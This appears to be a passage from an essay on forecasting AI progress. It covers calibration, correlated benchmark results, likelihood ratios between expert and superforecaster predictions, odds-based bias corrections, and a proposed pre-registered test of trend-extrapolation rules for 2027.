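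A low probability can also come from the way a question divides up the possible answers. In the Manifold market on time horizons, bettors gave no range more than a 28% chance, so the correct range was bound to have a low probability.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that even a calibrated forecast looks biased when someone sorts the cases by outcome. A supermarket can't predict negative sales, so its forecast for every item that sold nothing was either too high or exactly right. The best-selling items will mostly have sold more than predicted, because good luck helped put them at the top. Tichy recommends sorting by forecast instead. If the supermarket predicted about ten sales for each of 500 items, those items should have averaged about ten sales.

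Sorting by outcome can also make a bad forecaster look good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first knew everything about each case except what was left to chance. The second always predicted the overall average. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added the same large amount to every forecast.

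| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. The same thing can happen in AI when people look back at the most surprising breakthroughs and ask who predicted them. Eric Schmidt was right about mathematics, but we can't tell from that alone whether he is a good forecaster or someone who usually predicts fast progress.

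The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a better test. Some participants gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they were calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. Epoch AI published the actual shares of ranges that did.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
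| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern about AI | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| AI companies' revenue | 58% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result, so the share for that benchmark may be out of date.) The ranges for revenue were much too narrow or in the wrong place. The benchmark ranges are some evidence against a general failure to foresee benchmark progress, but weaker evidence than their number, 684, suggests, because they concern only five results, all from the same year, and a single surprising score on Cybench made 39 people wrong at once.

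### What four results are worth as evidence

Calibration concerns one forecaster's probabilities. We can compare two forecasters with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. This ratio also avoids the problem of how finely a question is divided, because both forecasters faced the same divisions.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
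|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the results are independent, the ratios multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would then be 98.5% sure that it was the experts.

But better language models could raise all the scores, so the results were not independent. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose language models will improve either quickly or slowly. If they improve quickly, each of the four results has an 80% chance of occurring, and if they improve slowly, each has a 2% chance. Apart from this, the results are independent. A forecaster who gives a probability f to quick improvement should give all four results together a probability of

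f × 0.8⁴ + (1 − f) × 0.02⁴.

Setting f to 10% gives each result a 9.8% chance, close to the superforecasters' average, and setting it to 29% gives each a 24.6% chance, the experts' average. The chance of all four results is then 4.1% with the superforecasters' f and 11.9% with the experts', a ratio of 2.9. Any one result alone would have given a ratio of 2.5, so the other three add little. Someone who started from even odds should be about 74% sure that the experts understood AI progress better.

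The shared cause also makes the superforecasters' mistake look less extreme, because one bad judgement about language models affected all four forecasts. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of occurring. In the model, the chance is about 1 in 24.

The real results probably shared less than this model assumes, but benchmark scores do tend to move together. Epoch AI ranked models on a range of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even between different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68. A standard formula says that n equally correlated measurements are worth about

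n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.73, four results are worth about 1.25 independent ones, and the ratio of 65 shrinks to about 3.7. This is only a rough guide, because agreement between rankings of models is not the same as agreement between forecasting errors. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart makes the correlations higher.

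The cause of the correlation is less clear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or companies may be working separately on many skills at once. In either case, forecasters would make correlated errors. Even if companies work on each skill separately, a forecaster who underestimates their budgets will underestimate progress on many tests.

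### How to correct a biased forecaster

When a forecaster has a long record of being too low, other people can adjust the forecasts. As with extrapolating success rates, it is better to work with odds than with percentage points, so the adjustment multiplies the odds by a constant c:

new odds = old odds × c.

This is the same as adding log c to the logarithm of the odds, so statisticians call it a shift in log odds.

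Suppose a forecaster gave 40 AI milestones a 20% chance each, and 16 of them happened. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, but 40% of the milestones happened, which is odds of 0.67. So c is 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7. Multiplying the odds for the forecaster's other probabilities by c gives these corrections.

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 91% |
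| 95% | 98% |

Even with 40 independent milestones, any c from about 1.3 to 5 would be plausible. The four tournament results can't give a sensible value. Since all four events occurred, a larger c always fits better, and the best fit is infinite, which turns every forecast into a certainty. Anyone who estimates a correction only from events that happened will have this problem.

Forecasters also need to know which kind of bias they are correcting. Metaculus "extremises" its combined forecasts, moving them further from 50%, to offset systematic biases in human judgement. That helps when a group's forecasts are too close to 50%. But extremising lowers a 20% forecast, whereas the correction above doubles it, so using the wrong one would make the forecast worse.

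### When the correction misfires

A correction for past errors goes wrong if the forecasters have already made it themselves. In the AI Digest survey, people who forecast FrontierMath before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual score of 40.7%, or roughly 28%. The median after the announcement was about 10% above the score, or roughly 45%. The earlier group's odds were too low by a factor of about 1.7. Applying that factor to the later group would have raised its forecast to 58% and increased its error from about four points to about 18.

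The groups' relative positions can change too. After the 2022 tournament, it would have seemed sensible to correct superforecasters' forecasts more than experts'. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Applying the old corrections would have widened that gap.

The choice of questions can also create a bias. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Scores on these benchmarks have plenty of room to rise, while people lose interest in tests that models have nearly mastered. A correction learned from new, difficult tests might therefore fail on older ones. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the median forecast of 88% was already too high, so an upward correction would have increased the error.

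The bias also differs between kinds of question. In the AI Digest survey, revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, while public concern was about 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% forecast. Applying the revenue correction to public concern would have raised that forecast to 3.8%, further from the result. *AI 2027* would have needed a downward correction, since progress in 2025 was slower than in its scenario. A correction should therefore apply only to the group of forecasters and the kind of question it was based on.

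### From next year's benchmarks to general AI

Nobody can score a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive until it does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on MMLU by a given year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence. AI researchers know the subject but have little training in forecasting, and superforecasters have the opposite problem. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more.

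Older forecasts of human-level AI are not encouraging. The review cites an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing, though the data for this finding are limited.

Sarma and colleagues still treat the recent move towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but they rate specific dates as a weak signal. Their review is a broad synthesis that language models drafted and people checked. Its ratings reflect how consistent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all see the same new AI models and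 benchmark results. Their forecasts may have moved together for that single reason, as the four tournament results did.

The AI Digest survey shows that accurate short-run forecasts can be little evidence for a long-run one. Its forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that this would "naively" suggest that such machines are on track for 2030. But forecasters who gave later dates did just as well on the benchmark questions. If two groups give the results about the same probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the results are no reason to prefer either group's date.

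Even a clear error in a short-run forecast doesn't determine how far to move a long-run one. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. Suppose models reach eight-hour tasks in early 2027, over three years ahead of the experts' date. If the experts were wrong only about progress up to that point, their 2050 date should move to about 2047. If all progress is about six times as fast as they expected, it should move to about 2030. The early result is consistent with both dates, so choosing between them requires evidence about progress beyond eight-hour tasks.

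Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report shows how a good track record can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the report was right about most of what its critics disputed, including that more computing power would keep improving AI. Someone scoring those claims a few years later would have ranked Cotra very highly. Yet the same post judges the report's central date, in the 2050s, to be about 20 years too late. The event hasn't happened yet, so that judgement could be wrong, but by 2022 Cotra had also moved the date up to 2040. A forecaster can be right that computing power matters and wrong about how much of it general AI needs or how quickly companies will get it.

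It helps to choose short-run questions on which people with different long-run views disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

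To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each answer had a likelihood ratio of 3, the sceptic would need about five independent answers, all pointing toward catastrophe. Five benchmark scores that rose for the same reason wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent.

Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to extend those weights to long-run forecasts.

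### Scoring people or scoring rules

People's records are useful for deciding whom to ask, but unreliable for choosing a default. People change their methods, and in a contest with hundreds of entrants and a handful of questions, some of the leaders were lucky. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, soon revised her forecasts for 2026. Three members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench and public concern, but did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress.

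The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the LEAP panellists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. That is worth doing, but when scores on a test have jumped, the most accurate people will tend to be those who forecast highest. Some of them may resemble the extremist in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. The institute can guard against this by also scoring them on questions where progress was slow.

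"Assume the trend continues" and "assume a slowdown" are both rules, so researchers can score them without wondering whether whoever proposed them was lucky or has since changed approach. They can also check whether human judgement improves on such rules, which it did not clearly do in the 2022 tournament.

### A fair test of the defaults

Researchers could run such a test for 2027, publishing the rules, questions and scoring method before the year begins. They should include a rule that predicts faster progress than the trend, since the record of underestimates seems to support one. The example below starts from a 27-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. The damped rule uses 80% of the trend in the first year, and the slowdown rule uses half.

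| Rule | Doublings in one year | Horizon after one year | Independent results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster (1.5 times the trend) | 5.0 | about 860 hours | 2 or 3 |
| Trend | 3.3 | 270 hours | |
| Damped trend | 2.7 | 170 hours | about 14 |
| Slowdown | 1.7 | 86 hours | 2 or 3 |

The last column shows how many results it would typically take to favour the trend over the other rule by 20 to 1, if the trend is right. The calculation assumes that results usually miss the correct rule's forecast by about one doubling. A single result may do little to separate two rules. For example, a measurement of 150 hours would be only 1.4 times as likely under the damped trend as under the full trend, though about 24 times as likely as under the faster rule.

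The researchers should choose questions by a criterion that doesn't depend on how quickly scores are rising. They might take every benchmark with at least two years of results, including those that models have nearly mastered and those on which they have barely improved. Each question should specify a version of the test, because a change of tasks like METR's in January 2026 could determine which rule does best. The researchers should also fix in advance which years each rule uses to estimate the trend, since that choice could determine the result too.

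Every rule should also give a range of probabilities, using the same method to produce it. Otherwise a rule might win because its author was better at judging uncertainty. A suitable score is the logarithm of the probability that a rule gave to the result. If the results are independent, the difference between two rules' total scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

Benchmark results from the same year won't be independent, so adding more benchmarks won't make the test quick. If the results are correlated at 0.73, 20 benchmarks in one year are worth only about 1.3 independent results. At that rate, and if successive years are independent, distinguishing the trend from a slowdown would take about two years, and distinguishing it from the damped trend would take about ten.

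Running the rules on past data would be faster, but people who already know what happened in 2025 may choose the rules that fit it. Revenue, the use of AI at work and public opinion could add more independent results. The researchers should score these measures separately, since the best default for benchmarks may not be the best one for other measures.
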